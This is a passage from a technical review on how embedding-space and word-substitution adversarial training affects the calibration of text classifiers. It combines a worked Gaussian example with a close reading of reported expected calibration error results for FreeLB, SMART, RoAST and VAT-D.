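An invented example, with a single number $x$ in place of a text, shows where underconfidence comes from. Half the inputs have the label $y=+1$ and follow a normal distribution around $m$ with variance $s^2$. The other half have the label $y=-1$ and follow one around $-m$ with the same variance. Dividing one bell curve by the other gives the odds at each point, and the logarithm of the odds is

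$$\log\frac{P(y=+1\mid x)}{P(y=-1\mid x)}=\frac{(x+m)^2-(x-m)^2}{2s^2}=\frac{2m}{s^2}\,x$$

A model whose log-odds are $wx$ is perfectly calibrated when its slope $w$ is $2m/s^2$. Standard training with cross-entropy finds this slope if it has enough data.

Adversarial training moves each input by up to $e$, which is smaller than $m$, in the direction that raises the loss. For any positive slope, the worst move is the full distance towards the other class, so the loss becomes

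$$\mathbb{E}\,\log\bigl(1+\exp(-w(yx-e))\bigr)$$

The moved inputs again form two bell curves with variance $s^2$, now centred at $m-e$ and $-(m-e)$. Training on them is the original problem with the classes closer together, so the best slope is $2(m-e)/s^2$.

With $m=1$, $s=1$ and $e=0.25$, adversarial training reduces the slope from 2 to 1.5. At $x=1$ the adversarially trained model's confidence is 0.818, but the correct value is 0.881. The decision boundary stays at zero, so both models predict the same class for every input. The table compares the two models on clean inputs and on inputs shifted towards the other class, with the signed confidence gap (confidence minus accuracy) in brackets.

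| Shift | Accuracy of both models | Confidence, standard training | Confidence, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% (0) | 79.9% (−4.2) |
| 0.25 | 77.3% | 81.6% (+4.3) | 77.3% (0) |
| 0.5 | 69.1% | 79.6% (+10.5) | 75.2% (+6.1) |

The adversarially trained model is underconfident on clean inputs, exactly calibrated at the shift used in training, and overconfident at twice that shift. The same model can therefore be underconfident on clean text and overconfident under a strong attack.

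No single temperature corrects confidence on both clean and shifted inputs. Dividing the logits by $T$ changes the slope from 1.5 to $1.5/T$. Clean inputs need a slope of 2, so $T$ must be 0.75, but inputs shifted by 0.25 need $T=1$ and inputs shifted by 0.5 need $T=1.5$. A developer who fits the temperature on clean data recovers exactly the standard model, including its overconfidence under attack. In this example, adversarial training has the same effect as standard training followed by a temperature of 1.33. In a real network, adversarial training may change more than the scale of the logits.

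Real classifiers also need different temperatures for easy and hard text. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on MNLI, the sentence-inference task, without adversarial training. Temperature scaling cut its expected calibration error (ECE) from 9.50 to 0.90 points on MNLI, but only from 61.14 to 45.57 on the harder ANLI set.

### How far the underconfidence result extends

The calibration at the training shift extends beyond bell curves. Frank and Niles-Weed (2022), in *Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification*, prove that, under general conditions with two labels, a model that minimises the adversarial loss also minimises the ordinary loss on optimally attacked inputs. Cross-entropy is lowest when a model gives the true probabilities, so the ideal adversarially trained model is calibrated on those attacked inputs. The example meets the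 theorem's conditions, so even a far more flexible model could not reach a lower adversarial loss than the one with slope 1.5.

This holds only at the optimum. *Sensitivity Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that adversarial training does not explicitly enforce calibration under perturbation. If the data is limited or training ends away from the optimum, no term in the loss restores calibration.

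Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, derive underconfidence on clean inputs in another way. Let $z$ be the true probability of a label and $\beta$ the most that a permitted attack can change the model's probability for it. With two labels and unlimited data, they find that the best probability for the model to give on the clean input is

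$$\alpha = z-\beta(2z-1)=(1-2\beta)\,z+\beta$$

If $z$ is 0.9 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the model should output 0.82. The second form is the optimum for label smoothing that spreads a share $2\beta$ of the target probability evenly over both labels. On this account, adversarial training acts like label smoothing that is strongest where an attack can move the prediction most. In Desai and Durrett's experiments with RoBERTa, label smoothing raised ECE on familiar text and lowered it on hard text, so adversarial training would plausibly do the same.

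The formula is approximate because the derivation holds $\beta$ fixed and treats each input separately. In the bell-curve example, an attack at $x=1$ lowers the model's probability by 0.063. The formula gives 0.833, while the exact value is 0.818. Both are below the correct probability of 0.881.

The assumption of unlimited data is a more serious limitation. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) prove in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* that ordinary logistic regression is overconfident even when the data comes from a logistic model and there are many more examples than parameters. With finite data, then, adversarial training makes a model underconfident only if its effect outweighs this existing tendency towards overconfidence. If it offsets only part of that tendency, the model becomes better calibrated on clean inputs.

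### Overconfidence when the model fits everything

Overlap between the bell curves keeps the slope finite, because some inputs always fall on the wrong side of zero and a steeper slope increases their loss. But a finite training set may contain no such inputs. Suppose it has inputs only at 1 and −1, and $e$ is still 0.25. The loss on each is $\log(1+\exp(-0.75w))$, which keeps falling as the slope grows, from 0.20 at a slope of 2 to 0.05 at 4 and 0.002 at 8. Confidence at $x=1$ rises from 0.88 to 0.98 to 0.9997, even though 0.88 is still correct for new inputs there.

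*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) analyses adversarial training for logistic regression with many inputs. When an attack can change each input by up to $\epsilon$, the worst case lowers the true label's score by $\epsilon\|w\|_1$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. This resembles weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small, but it applies inside the loss rather than being added to it, so it fades once predictions are confident enough that the loss is almost flat. The paper adds that this need not happen, because adversarial training just worsens the fit if the model can't fit the data. *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) argues that, at a medium attack radius, the penalty still acts like an ordinary one for much of a newly initialised model's training.

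In linear models, whether adversarial training has a finite solution depends on the margin of the training set, which is the distance from the best separating boundary to the nearest example. *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2019) proves that if the perturbation radius is smaller than the margin, the adversarial loss can approach zero but no finite weights minimise it, so the weights grow without limit. If the radius is larger than the margin, there is a single finite solution, which is also the solution of clean training with an explicit penalty on the size of the weights.

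When the perturbation radius is smaller than the margin, adversarial training can make a model more confident than clean training of the same length. Li, Fang and colleagues show that, with a suitable radius, the loss on clean training data falls almost exponentially faster under adversarial training than under clean training. In the two-input example, this happens because the gradient shrinks more slowly as the slope $w$ grows, roughly like $\exp(-0.75w)$ instead of $\exp(-w)$. After many steps, the adversarially trained slope is larger by a factor that approaches 1.33. With overlapping classes, the same radius made the slope smaller by that factor.

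Deep networks have no such exact line, but they can often fit all their training data. Guo and colleagues noted that once a network classifies nearly every training example correctly, it can reduce the loss further by raising its confidence. Bringing cross-entropy to zero would take infinite weights. Guo and colleagues also noted that a network can overfit the loss while its accuracy is still improving. Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, tracked this overfitting in an image classifier with standard training. After epoch 150, when they lowered the learning rate, its average test loss rose. The whole increase came from misclassified images, on which the classifier became increasingly certain.

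### Evidence from pretrained text models

Zhu and Rao (2023), in *Exploring Robust Overfitting for Pre-trained Language Models*, found that adversarial training can reach the same state on text. They trained BERT-base on SST-2 film reviews with three embedding-space methods, FreeLB, TAVAT and InfoBERT, using ten attack steps. The loss on attacked training texts fell to nearly zero within a few epochs, while the loss on attacked test texts rose over the 100 epochs. They saw similar overfitting on AG News, the news-topic task, and with DeBERTa-v3-base.

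Zhu and Rao attacked the altered training texts again from new random starting points to check whether the models had memorised those texts. The loss stayed low for FreeLB and TAVAT, but it rose sharply when the new attacks took more than about ten steps. The models had therefore learned to resist little more than the attack used in training.

An average loss of 0.01 corresponds to a typical probability of 99% for the true label, so the models must have been almost certain on the attacked training texts. The rising test loss is weaker evidence of overconfidence, because falling accuracy would also raise it. Zhu and Rao did not report ECE, and they ran each experiment once. The attacks were also mild, because FreeLB moved in steps of 0.01 and ten steps could add at most 0.1 to the shift, far below the stated limit of 1. In the same study, longer searches led to higher adversarial training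 loss, presumably because the resulting attacks are harder to memorise.

A method called flooding stopped the test loss from rising, which also suggests that the models had been too certain. Moderate dropout and weight decay did not stop the rise. Flooding replaces the loss $J$ with $|J-b|+b$, so that training pushes the loss back up whenever it drops below $b$. The best value of $b$ was 0.2, which keeps the typical probability of the true label in training near 82%. Flooding didn't always help against word substitutions. On SST-2 under TextFooler, it raised FreeLB's accuracy from 8.9% to 11.9% but lowered TAVAT's from 14.6% to 11.2%.

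Training length also affects the comparison with standard fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues identified two phases in the standard fine-tuning of T5 and RoBERTa. In the under-fitted phase, accuracy and confidence rise at different speeds, and ECE rises and falls with the gap between them. In the over-fitted phase, accuracy barely changes while confidence keeps rising, so ECE grows. More training steps and more trainable parameters both moved models towards the over-fitted phase.

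The evidence for these phases does not come from adversarial training, but they may affect how it compares with standard training. Altered texts are harder to fit, so an adversarially trained model may still be in the under-fitted phase after a standard model has moved past it in the same number of steps. It would then be less confident only because it had made less progress, and the difference could disappear or reverse with further training. A comparison at one fixed number of epochs can't rule this out.

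### Consistency penalties and the size of the shift

Both predictions so far assume that training pushes the altered copy towards its true label. A consistency penalty, as in SMART, does not push confidence towards any particular level. The penalty is zero for a model that assigns 50% probability to each label for every text, and also for one that is 100% certain of the same answer on both versions.

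The penalty is largest at intermediate confidence. For an input at $x=1$ and a copy at 0.75, the symmetrised KL divergence that SMART uses gives a penalty of 0.002 when the model's confidence on the clean input is 60%, 0.032 at 88%, 0.029 at 98%, and 0.002 again at 99.99%. The penalty peaks at about 94%, so minimising it lowers confidence that is below the peak and raises confidence that is above it. The model's overall confidence therefore depends heavily on the clean cross-entropy, which drives a model that fits its training texts towards certainty. Late in training, the penalty may add to overconfidence.

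A tiny radius should have little effect under either kind of loss. If $e$ in the bell-curve example is 0.0025 instead of 0.25, adversarial training lowers confidence at $x=1$ by only about 0.05 points. A consistency penalty shrinks even faster because, for small shifts, it is proportional to the square of the radius, so a radius 100 times smaller makes the penalty about 10,000 times smaller.

SMART's stated limit on the shift is 0.00001 per embedding entry. A text of 128 tokens has 98,304 entries, so by the reasoning of Goodfellow and colleagues, the shift can change a logit by at most about 0.98 times the average absolute slope per entry. Moving a logit by 1 would require an average of about 1, and a model that steep would be highly unstable under the much larger shifts of FreeLB. If SMART clearly changes calibration, the more likely causes are its proximal term, which limits how far predictions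 move in one update, or a larger radius in the released code.

Methods that cover large regions are more likely to produce underconfidence, because a model may be unable to fit all the altered copies. ASCC, which trains on mixtures of synonyms, lowered BERT's clean accuracy on IMDB by about 15 points, which suggests that the task had become much harder. Interval bound propagation, which trains on an upper bound of the loss over all substitutions, can penalise large logits directly. In the earlier example of the bound, the true label's logit leads by 1.5 on the clean text but trails by 0.5 in the worst case. Doubling every logit cuts the clean loss from 0.20 to 0.05 but raises the bound from 0.97 to 1.31. If the two are weighted equally, the training loss rises from 0.59 to 0.68, so on such texts the less confident predictions give the lower loss.

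## Controlled comparisons of embedding-space training

Most of the direct evidence on embedding-space training and calibration comes from a 2020 study of BERT and a 2023 study of six encoders, mainly RoBERTa-large. Both compared embedding-space training with standard fine-tuning on the same data over several random seeds. Expected calibration error (ECE) rose or fell by less than 2 points in most comparisons, and simpler methods often lowered it by more.

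### Virtual adversarial training on topic classification

Kong, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrated Language Model Fine-Tuning for In- and Out-of-Distribution Data*, trained BERT-base on posts from 20 newsgroups, scientific articles from Web of Science and questions from Yahoo. They made two datasets from each source, one with all its categories and one with some held out. Without correction, BERT was more accurate than a small convolutional network on the 15-category newsgroup set (87.4% against 83.9%), but its ECE was more than twice as high (9.5 points against 4.0).

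Kong and colleagues included virtual adversarial training in their comparison, which is close to SMART's consistency penalty without the proximal term. They tried shifts of 0.001, 0.0001 and 0.00001, the range they took from SMART, and kept whichever gave the lowest ECE on held-out data. The table gives ECE on clean test text in percentage points, averaged over five seeds.

| Dataset | Labels | Standard | Virtual adversarial | Temperature scaling | Label smoothing |
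|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroups, reduced | 15 | 9.24 | 9.07 | 4.42 | 4.35 |
| Newsgroups | 20 | 11.61 | 11.28 | 8.17 | 6.15 |
| Web of Science, reduced | 100 | 6.81 | 7.27 | 3.63 | 4.35 |
| Web of Science | 134 | 6.74 | 6.76 | 4.43 | 4.67 |
| Yahoo, reduced | 8 | 10.11 | 10.96 | 5.18 | 4.89 |
| Yahoo | 10 | 10.54 | 7.92 | 4.24 | 3.61 |

Virtual adversarial training lowered ECE on three datasets and raised it on three, and five of the six changes were smaller than a point. The average fell from 9.2 to 8.9 points, but without the full Yahoo set it rose from 8.9 to 9.1. The improvement on the full Yahoo set is hard to trust because ECE rose on the reduced Yahoo set, which has eight of the same ten categories, the same number of training texts per category and the same training settings. Kong and colleagues give no standard deviations, so seed noise could account for any of these differences.

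Temperature scaling of the standard model beat virtual adversarial training on all six datasets, as did the other six methods in the study, including label smoothing and averaging predictions over random dropout patterns. Kong and colleagues did not fit a temperature to the adversarially trained models, so their results can't show whether the two kinds of training would still differ once both had the right logit scale.

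This null result is more informative because the shift size was selected by ECE, which should have found any of the three sizes that reliably improved calibration. But all three are tiny, and in theory a consistency penalty should hardly affect confidence at such sizes. The result is therefore only weak evidence about FreeLB, which uses much larger shifts and trains towards the true label.

Kong and colleagues' own method shows that shifts this small can accompany a large change in calibration if the training target is different. One of its two parts searches for a shift, with entries of 0.001, that raises the loss, then trains the model to spread its probability evenly over the labels at the shifted point. Used alone, this part cut ECE from 9.24 to 6.51 on the reduced newsgroup set and from 11.61 to 7.98 on the full one. Virtual adversarial training uses a similar search but trains the model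 to match its prediction on the clean input, however confident that prediction was.

The other part moves a text's embedding slightly towards that of another training text and mixes 10% of the second text's label into the target. With the smallest shift tested, 0.00001, it gave an ECE of 4.69 on the reduced newsgroup set and 6.35 on the full one. Label smoothing gave 4.35 and 6.15. Since a shift of that size barely alters the input, the softened labels probably account for most of the effect on calibration.

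The study also tested whether low confidence helps to find wrong answers, scoring this by the average F1 of error detection over confidence thresholds from 0 to 0.5. Virtual adversarial training raised the score on four of the six datasets. It also raised the equivalent score for spotting unfamiliar text on five of six, most clearly when a newsgroup classifier received film reviews (from 21.65 to 29.62). Temperature scaling scored higher than virtual adversarial training in eleven of these twelve tests. Any method that pushes confidence below 0.5 on errors and unfamiliar text can raise the score, so it depends on the level of confidence as well as on how well confidence separates right from wrong.

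### FreeLB, SMART and one-step shifts on RoBERTa-large

In *ROAST*, Kim, Mao and colleagues (2023) tested larger shifts and harder text. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large for ten epochs on SST-2 film reviews or MNLI sentence pairs, with three seeds per method, and averaged ECE over many test sets. The 11 sentiment sets were the SST-2 validation set, five sets from other sources such as Yelp and Amazon reviews, and five adversarial sets. The 18 inference sets were two MNLI validation sets, seven sets from other sources and nine adversarial sets.

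Their own method, RoAST, combines an embedding shift with restricted weight updates. The shift takes a single step along the gradient $g$ of the loss with respect to the embeddings $x$, scaled so that its largest entry is $\delta = 0.1$:

$$\tilde{x} = x+\delta\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_\infty}$$

The model then trains on both versions, with a consistency penalty between them:

$$L = \ell(x,y)+\ell(\tilde{x},y)+\lambda\bigl[\mathrm{KL}\bigl(f(x)\,\|\,f(\tilde{x})\bigr)+\mathrm{KL}\bigl(f(\tilde{x})\,\|\,f(x)\bigr)\bigr]$$

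Here $\ell$ is the cross-entropy loss and $\lambda$ is 0.01, 0.1 or 0.5. During each epoch, RoAST sums the squared gradients of each weight to measure how much it matters for the task. It then draws a random mask that is more likely to include important weights, and only the weights in the mask change in the next epoch. This is meant to keep the rest of the model close to its pretrained state, because Kim and colleagues expected adversarial training to move the weights further than standard fine-tuning does.

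In this comparison, all the competing perturbation methods use the same three-part loss and differ mainly in how they alter the input or the model. The FreeLB version tested therefore trains on clean text and has a consistency penalty, unlike the original. The shared loss makes the methods easier to compare with one another, but a difference from standard fine-tuning could come from the extra loss terms as well as from the adversarial search.

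The table gives mean ECE with standard deviations over seeds in the last column. Kim and colleagues call the one-step shift AdvEmbed. The shift's largest entry was probably 0.1 too, since RoAST without its masks has exactly the same scores as AdvEmbed in the ablation. The values for shifted and adversarial text are averages of the study's results for individual datasets.

| Training data and method | Clean | Other sources | Adversarial sets | All sets |
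|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, standard | 3.80 | 5.01 | 9.87 | 7.11 ± 0.82 |
| SST-2, FreeLB | 3.63 | 5.30 | 8.26 | 6.49 ± 0.51 |
| SST-2, SMART | 4.30 | 6.70 | 6.34 | 6.32 ± 0.34 |
| SST-2, one-step shift | 3.27 | 4.67 | 6.79 | 5.51 ± 0.16 |
| MNLI, standard | 10.57 | 13.09 | 12.76 | 12.64 ± 0.79 |
| MNLI, FreeLB | 9.15 | 13.14 | 12.26 | 12.26 ± 1.43 |
| MNLI, SMART | 10.25 | 11.80 | 11.37 | 11.41 ± 0.23 |
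| MNLI, one-step shift | 9.05 | 13.80 | 12.30 | 12.48 ± 0.71 |

Every adversarial method has a lower overall average than standard fine-tuning on both tasks. The largest difference is 1.60 points, for the one-step shift on SST-2. It is about three times its standard error, which is suggestive but not conclusive with only three runs per method. FreeLB's improvements of 0.62 and 0.38 points are about one standard error or less.

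FreeLB and SMART seem to have had only two runs each on MNLI. The per-dataset results look like averages of numbers with one decimal place. An average of three such numbers, rounded to two decimals, ends in 0, 3 or 7, but all 36 ECE values for these two methods end in 0 or 5, as averages of two would.

Kim and colleagues also tried FreeLB++, Li and colleagues' variant that takes ten steps with no radius limit. On SST-2 its mean ECE was 5.44, a point below that of ordinary FreeLB. This fits the expectation that larger shifts affect confidence more. Kim and colleagues give no standard deviation or breakdown by dataset for this run, so the improvement could come from any of the 11 test sets.

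### Clean text and transferred attacks

Calibration changed little on clean text, which is not apparent from the overall averages. On the SST-2 validation set, standard fine-tuning had an ECE of 3.80 ± 0.37, compared with 3.63 ± 1.43 for FreeLB, 4.30 ± 0.49 for SMART and 3.27 ± 0.19 for the one-step shift. The set has only 872 sentences, so sampling noise in the accuracy alone is about 0.6 points. On MNLI, FreeLB and the one-step shift had ECEs roughly 1.5 points lower than standard fine-tuning, but the standard model's ECE varied between seeds by 0.96 points on one validation set and 2.29 on the other.

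The results are just as mixed on text from other sources. FreeLB made almost no difference. SMART raised ECE by 1.7 points on sentiment and lowered it by 1.3 on natural language inference. The one-step shift lowered ECE on sentiment and raised it on inference, both by smaller amounts.

The clearest improvement was on the adversarial sentiment sets, and much of it came from one set. Kim and colleagues ran the TextFooler word-substitution attack on a standard BERT and a standard RoBERTa and saved the altered texts as two test sets. Both are transferred attacks, but the RoBERTa set puts the standard model at a disadvantage because its texts were built against another RoBERTa with the same kind of training.

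On that set, standard fine-tuning had an ECE of 19.73, compared with 13.70 for FreeLB, 6.53 for SMART and 9.10 for the one-step shift. The average ECE over the other ten sentiment sets was 5.84 for standard fine-tuning, 5.77 for FreeLB, 6.30 for SMART and 5.15 for the one-step shift. Without that set, FreeLB's advantage almost disappears, SMART does worse than standard fine-tuning, and the one-step shift keeps an advantage of 0.7 points.

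Higher accuracy can account for the drop in ECE on the RoBERTa set. Standard fine-tuning classified 45.9% of those texts correctly, compared with 57.9% for FreeLB, 61.0% for the one-step shift and 65.3% for SMART. Each of these three methods raised accuracy by more than it lowered ECE, and some of the additional correct answers reflect which model the attack had targeted.

The set built against BERT is a fairer test because BERT is separate from the models being compared. ECE on this set was 5.57 for standard fine-tuning, 6.43 for FreeLB, 7.53 for SMART and 3.97 for the one-step shift. On the corresponding MNLI sets, ECE for FreeLB and the one-step shift was within about a point of the standard model's. SMART's ECE was nearly twice the standard model's, at 12.15 and 13.35 against 6.80 and 6.93.

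The study's other adversarial sets include DynaSent and ANLI, whose sentences were written by people, many of them to fool an earlier model, and AdvGLUE, which combines 14 attack methods. The SST-2 part of AdvGLUE has only 148 sentences, too few for a stable ECE. With standard fine-tuning, its ECE varied by 5.06 points between seeds.

### Which way the errors run

Kim and colleagues don't report mean confidence, but accuracy and ECE limit its possible values. Overconfidence can contribute no more to ECE than the error rate, because even 100% confidence exceeds a bin's accuracy only by the bin's share of wrong answers. If ECE is above the error rate, some of it must come from underconfidence. If ECE is more than twice the error rate, underconfidence contributes more than overconfidence, so mean confidence is below accuracy.

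SMART exceeds this threshold on Yelp reviews. It got 3.77% of them wrong with an ECE of 7.73, so at least 3.96 points of the ECE came from underconfidence. The actual amount is probably larger, since it would be this low only if the model were completely certain of every wrong answer. Standard fine-tuning had an ECE of 5.30 on the same reviews with 3.57% errors, which implies at least 1.73 points of underconfidence but doesn't show whether the model was underconfident or overconfident overall.

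ANLI, the hard three-label inference set, allows a closer estimate of mean confidence. Mean confidence can't be higher than accuracy plus ECE, and it equals that sum if no bin is underconfident. That condition should nearly hold on ANLI's second and third rounds, because every method was right less than a third of the time and, with three labels, confidence can't fall below a third. The estimates of mean confidence for the two rounds are 54.6% and 53.7% for standard fine-tuning, 54.0% and 54.7% for FreeLB, 55.1% and 54.6% for the one-step shift, and 47.7% and 46.0% for SMART.

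SMART thus seems to have lowered the model's confidence, while FreeLB and the one-step shift left it almost unchanged. Lower confidence would also explain why SMART's ECE fell from about 26 points to 17 on the two ANLI rounds but rose on several sets that were easier for the model. Label smoothing had the same effect in Desai and Durrett's experiments.

Kong and colleagues found no consistent effect from a penalty much like SMART's. The difference may come from SMART's proximal term or from the possibly larger radius in its public code, which Kim and colleagues link to, but no experiment has tested the two separately.

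By the same calculation, the standard RoBERTa-large in this study can't have averaged more than about 55% confidence on ANLI, whereas Chen and colleagues' T5 averaged 86%. On clean MNLI, RoBERTa-large's ECE of 10 to 11 points slightly exceeds its error rate of about 10%, so some of its calibration error there was underconfidence too. Kim and colleagues mention no temperature scaling or label smoothing that would explain this. If their standard models had unusually low confidence, adversarial training had little overconfidence to remove.

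A few test sets also dominate the MNLI average. Two ANLI rounds and two question-answering sets, QNLI and NQ-NLI, account for half of the standard model's total across 18 sets. The question-answering sets have two labels instead of three, so Kim and colleagues merged "neutral" and "contradiction" into one. The paper doesn't specify how they computed confidence after the merger. If a model gives 0.45 to each merged label, its confidence could be 0.45 or 0.90, and the choice would greatly change ECE.

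### Results on six encoders

Kim and colleagues also compared standard fine-tuning with the one-step shift on five other large encoders, using the settings they had chosen for RoBERTa. The table gives mean ECE over all test sets, with standard deviations.

| Encoder | SST-2, standard | SST-2, one-step | MNLI, standard | MNLI, one-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 9.21 ± 2.01 | 9.46 ± 1.67 | 23.03 ± 0.58 | 18.50 ± 2.31 |
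| RoBERTa | 7.11 ± 0.82 | 5.51 ± 0.16 | 12.64 ± 0.79 | 12.48 ± 0.71 |
| ALBERT | 8.71 ± 2.34 | 5.88 ± 0.30 | 10.25 ± 0.92 | 10.92 ± 0.68 |
| XLNet | 6.57 ± 0.46 | 7.56 ± 1.59 | 14.04 ± 1.66 | 12.69 ± 0.54 |
| ELECTRA | 4.92 ± 0.07 | 5.20 ± 1.78 | 13.87 ± 5.47 | 12.96 ± 2.51 |
| DeBERTa | 6.63 ± 0.69 | 6.08 ± 5.72 | 15.87 ± 7.81 | 13.29 ± 1.94 |

The one-step shift lowered ECE for three of the six encoders on SST-2 and for five of the six on MNLI. Mean ECE across the encoders fell from 7.2 to 6.6 points on SST-2 and from 15.0 to 13.5 on MNLI. Chance would often produce eight improvements in twelve comparisons, and many of the changes are smaller than the spread between seeds. The largest change, 4.5 points, was for BERT on MNLI, which started out as by far the worst-calibrated model in the table.

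Full RoAST, with its masks, lowered ECE in ten of the twelve cases. The masks barely changed ECE (5.45 against 5.51) for RoBERTa on SST-2, the case Kim and colleagues examined most closely. A GPT-2 classifier showed no clear benefit from either method.

### Random perturbations and weight constraints

An adversarial search may not be necessary for these gains. R-Drop runs each text through the model twice with different random dropout and penalises differences between the two outputs, and HiddenCut deletes random stretches of the model's internal features. Both use a loss of the same form as the adversarial methods. On SST-2, R-Drop had a mean ECE of 6.05 ± 0.87, and HiddenCut matched the best adversarial results with 5.47 ± 0.43. On MNLI, their ECEs were 11.73 and 11.83 respectively, better than FreeLB and the one-step shift and slightly worse than SMART.

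R3F comes closer to a direct test. Like SMART, it penalises changes in prediction under tiny embedding shifts, but it draws the shifts at random, whereas SMART searches for the worst case. R3F's ECE was 5.83 ± 0.15 on SST-2 and 11.39 ± 1.25 on MNLI, compared with 6.32 and 11.41 for SMART. Random noise therefore did at least as well as the worst-case search, but the comparison is inexact because SMART also has a proximal term.

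Other methods leave the inputs unchanged and limit how far the weights move from their pretrained values. LP-FT first trains only the final classification layer and then fine-tunes the whole model. On SST-2, it had the lowest mean ECE in the study, 4.05 ± 0.20. Its clean ECE was 3.83, about the same as with standard fine-tuning, so the improvement came from unfamiliar and adversarial text. On MNLI it gave no improvement. Kim and colleagues tuned its learning rate over a range extending down to a tenth of the standard one, so slower training may explain part of the SST-2 result.

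Weight consolidation, which penalises the distance from the pretrained weights, had the lowest ECE on MNLI (10.84 ± 0.90) and the second lowest on SST-2 (5.01 ± 0.27). Across encoders, however, it lowered ECE in only seven of twelve cases, one fewer than the one-step shift.

Kim and colleagues also added the embedding shift to these weight-based methods, which isolates the shift's effect better than comparing it with standard fine-tuning. In the table, selective updating means training only the weights with high importance scores, a step that RoAST builds on. They tested it only on SST-2.

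| Method | SST-2 without shift | SST-2 with shift | MNLI without shift | MNLI with shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 7.11 | 5.51 | 12.64 | 12.48 |
| Weight consolidation | 5.01 | 4.99 | 10.84 | 12.01 |
| LP-FT | 4.05 | 5.18 | 12.64 | 11.46 |
| Selective updating | 5.65 | 5.14 | not tested | not tested |

Adding the shift lowered ECE by an average of only 0.17 points across the seven comparisons. It helped standard fine-tuning most on SST-2, where selective updating without the shift reduced ECE by nearly as much. On the same dataset, the shift worsened the calibration of LP-FT, which was already well calibrated. These results suggest that embedding-space training acts like other forms of regularisation (constraints that limit overfitting), improves calibration no more than they do, and adds no reliable benefit when combined with them.

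### Training length

On RoBERTa-large, training length affected ECE more than any of the adversarial methods did. Kim and colleagues trained the model on SST-2 for 100 epochs with standard fine-tuning and a constant learning rate. Mean ECE over the 11 sets was 7.75 after 20 epochs, 9.81 after 40 and 10.62 after 100, compared with 7.11 in the usual ten-epoch run.

Lower accuracy could explain the whole increase in calibration error, even if confidence did not grow. Over the same period, clean accuracy fell from 96.29% to 93.31%, and accuracy on the adversarial sets fell from 66.30% to 58.28%. Averaged over all 11 sets, accuracy dropped by 5.9 points while ECE rose by 3.5. The ten-epoch run also used a decaying learning rate, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training length.

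Even so, training for 20 epochs instead of 10 under these conditions raised ECE by 0.64 points, about as much as FreeLB lowered it. A study that trained its standard and adversarial models on different schedules could easily find a difference of this size in either direction. Kim and colleagues used 10 epochs for their main comparisons, but they did not train FreeLB or SMART for 100 epochs to test whether adversarial training slows the deterioration.

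### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Later work adds little on FreeLB or SMART specifically. *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025) argues that smoothness penalties should improve calibration because they make confidence change gradually as the input changes. Virtual adversarial training enforces this kind of smoothness, but it barely changed BERT's ECE in Kong and colleagues' experiments.

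*Sensitivity Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models*, an April 2026 preprint, reports that training with projected gradient descent on the embeddings worsened calibration on all three of its tasks. ECE rose from 14.2 to 15.7 points on question answering, from 10.9 to 12.8 on sentence inference and from 8.8 to 10.3 on topic classification. Temperature scaling of the standard model roughly halved its ECE, to 7.1, 5.6 and 4.4 points. The adversarial training did work as a defence, improving accuracy under perturbation by 6 to 8 points.

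Clean accuracy fell by 1.1, 0.8 and 1.2 points on the three tasks. If the models were overconfident and their confidence stayed the same, these drops would explain most of the rise in ECE on two tasks and just under half of it on sentence inference. The preprint is weak evidence because it doesn't name the model or datasets in its experiments or give the number of seeds. It also doesn't specify which confidence measure its ECE uses, though it notes that researchers often derive a language model's confidence from the entropy of its predictions, which gives different values from the probability of the chosen answer.

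*Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reports a more favourable result from a different kind of training. It trained safety classifiers to give paraphrases of a text consistent scores, and ECE fell by up to 40%. This method varies the wording instead of perturbing the embeddings, so the result doesn't test FreeLB or SMART.

Abouzaid and colleagues (June 2026) tested FreeLB as a baseline on Llama 3 8B, a much larger model than the encoders in the earlier studies, but they measured only accuracy and attack success. Compared with the undefended model, FreeLB raised clean accuracy on a commonsense question set from 68% to 74% but lowered accuracy under attack from 48% to 22%. The paper gives no confidence scores for these answers, so its results can't extend the calibration comparison to larger models.

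## Word-substitution training and calibration

Researchers have measured calibration less often for word-substitution training than for training on perturbed embeddings. In 2023, Kim and colleagues tested two word-substitution methods, VAT-D and RIFT, on RoBERTa-large. Average expected calibration error (ECE) stayed within one point of standard fine-tuning. It fell slightly on film reviews for both methods and rose on natural language inference for RIFT.

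Replacing a word is a larger change than shifting its embedding, because it replaces the entire embedding and produces a new sentence that a person might label differently. Kim and colleagues note that word-level training often lowers clean accuracy and attribute this to the size of the changes.

### VAT-D

Park, Kim and Kang (2021), in *Consistency Training with Virtual Adversarial Discrete Perturbation*, introduced VAT-D, a word-level form of virtual adversarial training. It picks a quarter of a text's tokens (words or pieces of words) at random. For each one, a language model that predicts words from their context lists ten candidate replacements. VAT-D chooses the candidate $x$ with the highest value of

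$$\bigl(e(x)-e(x_m)\bigr)^{\top} g_m$$

where $x_m$ is the original token, $e$ gives the embeddings, and $g_m$ is the gradient of the consistency loss at that token. This estimates how much the swap would raise the loss. VAT-D then makes all the swaps at once.

The gradient of VAT-D's consistency loss would be zero at the clean text, as in virtual adversarial training. VAT-D avoids this by sharpening the clean prediction, dividing its logits by a temperature $T$ below 1, rather than by starting from a random shift as virtual adversarial training does. Park and colleagues used $T = 0.5$ for topic classification and $T = 0.75$ for ANLI, a hard natural language inference dataset.

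VAT-D also uses the sharpened prediction as the training target for the altered text. With two labels, a confidence of 0.80 on the original text becomes a target of 0.94 at $T=0.5$ or 0.86 at $T=0.75$. If the model learns to give 0.94 to both texts, the next target at $T=0.5$ is 0.996. Unlike SMART's penalty, VAT-D's penalty keeps pushing confidence up, so in theory VAT-D should tend towards overconfidence.

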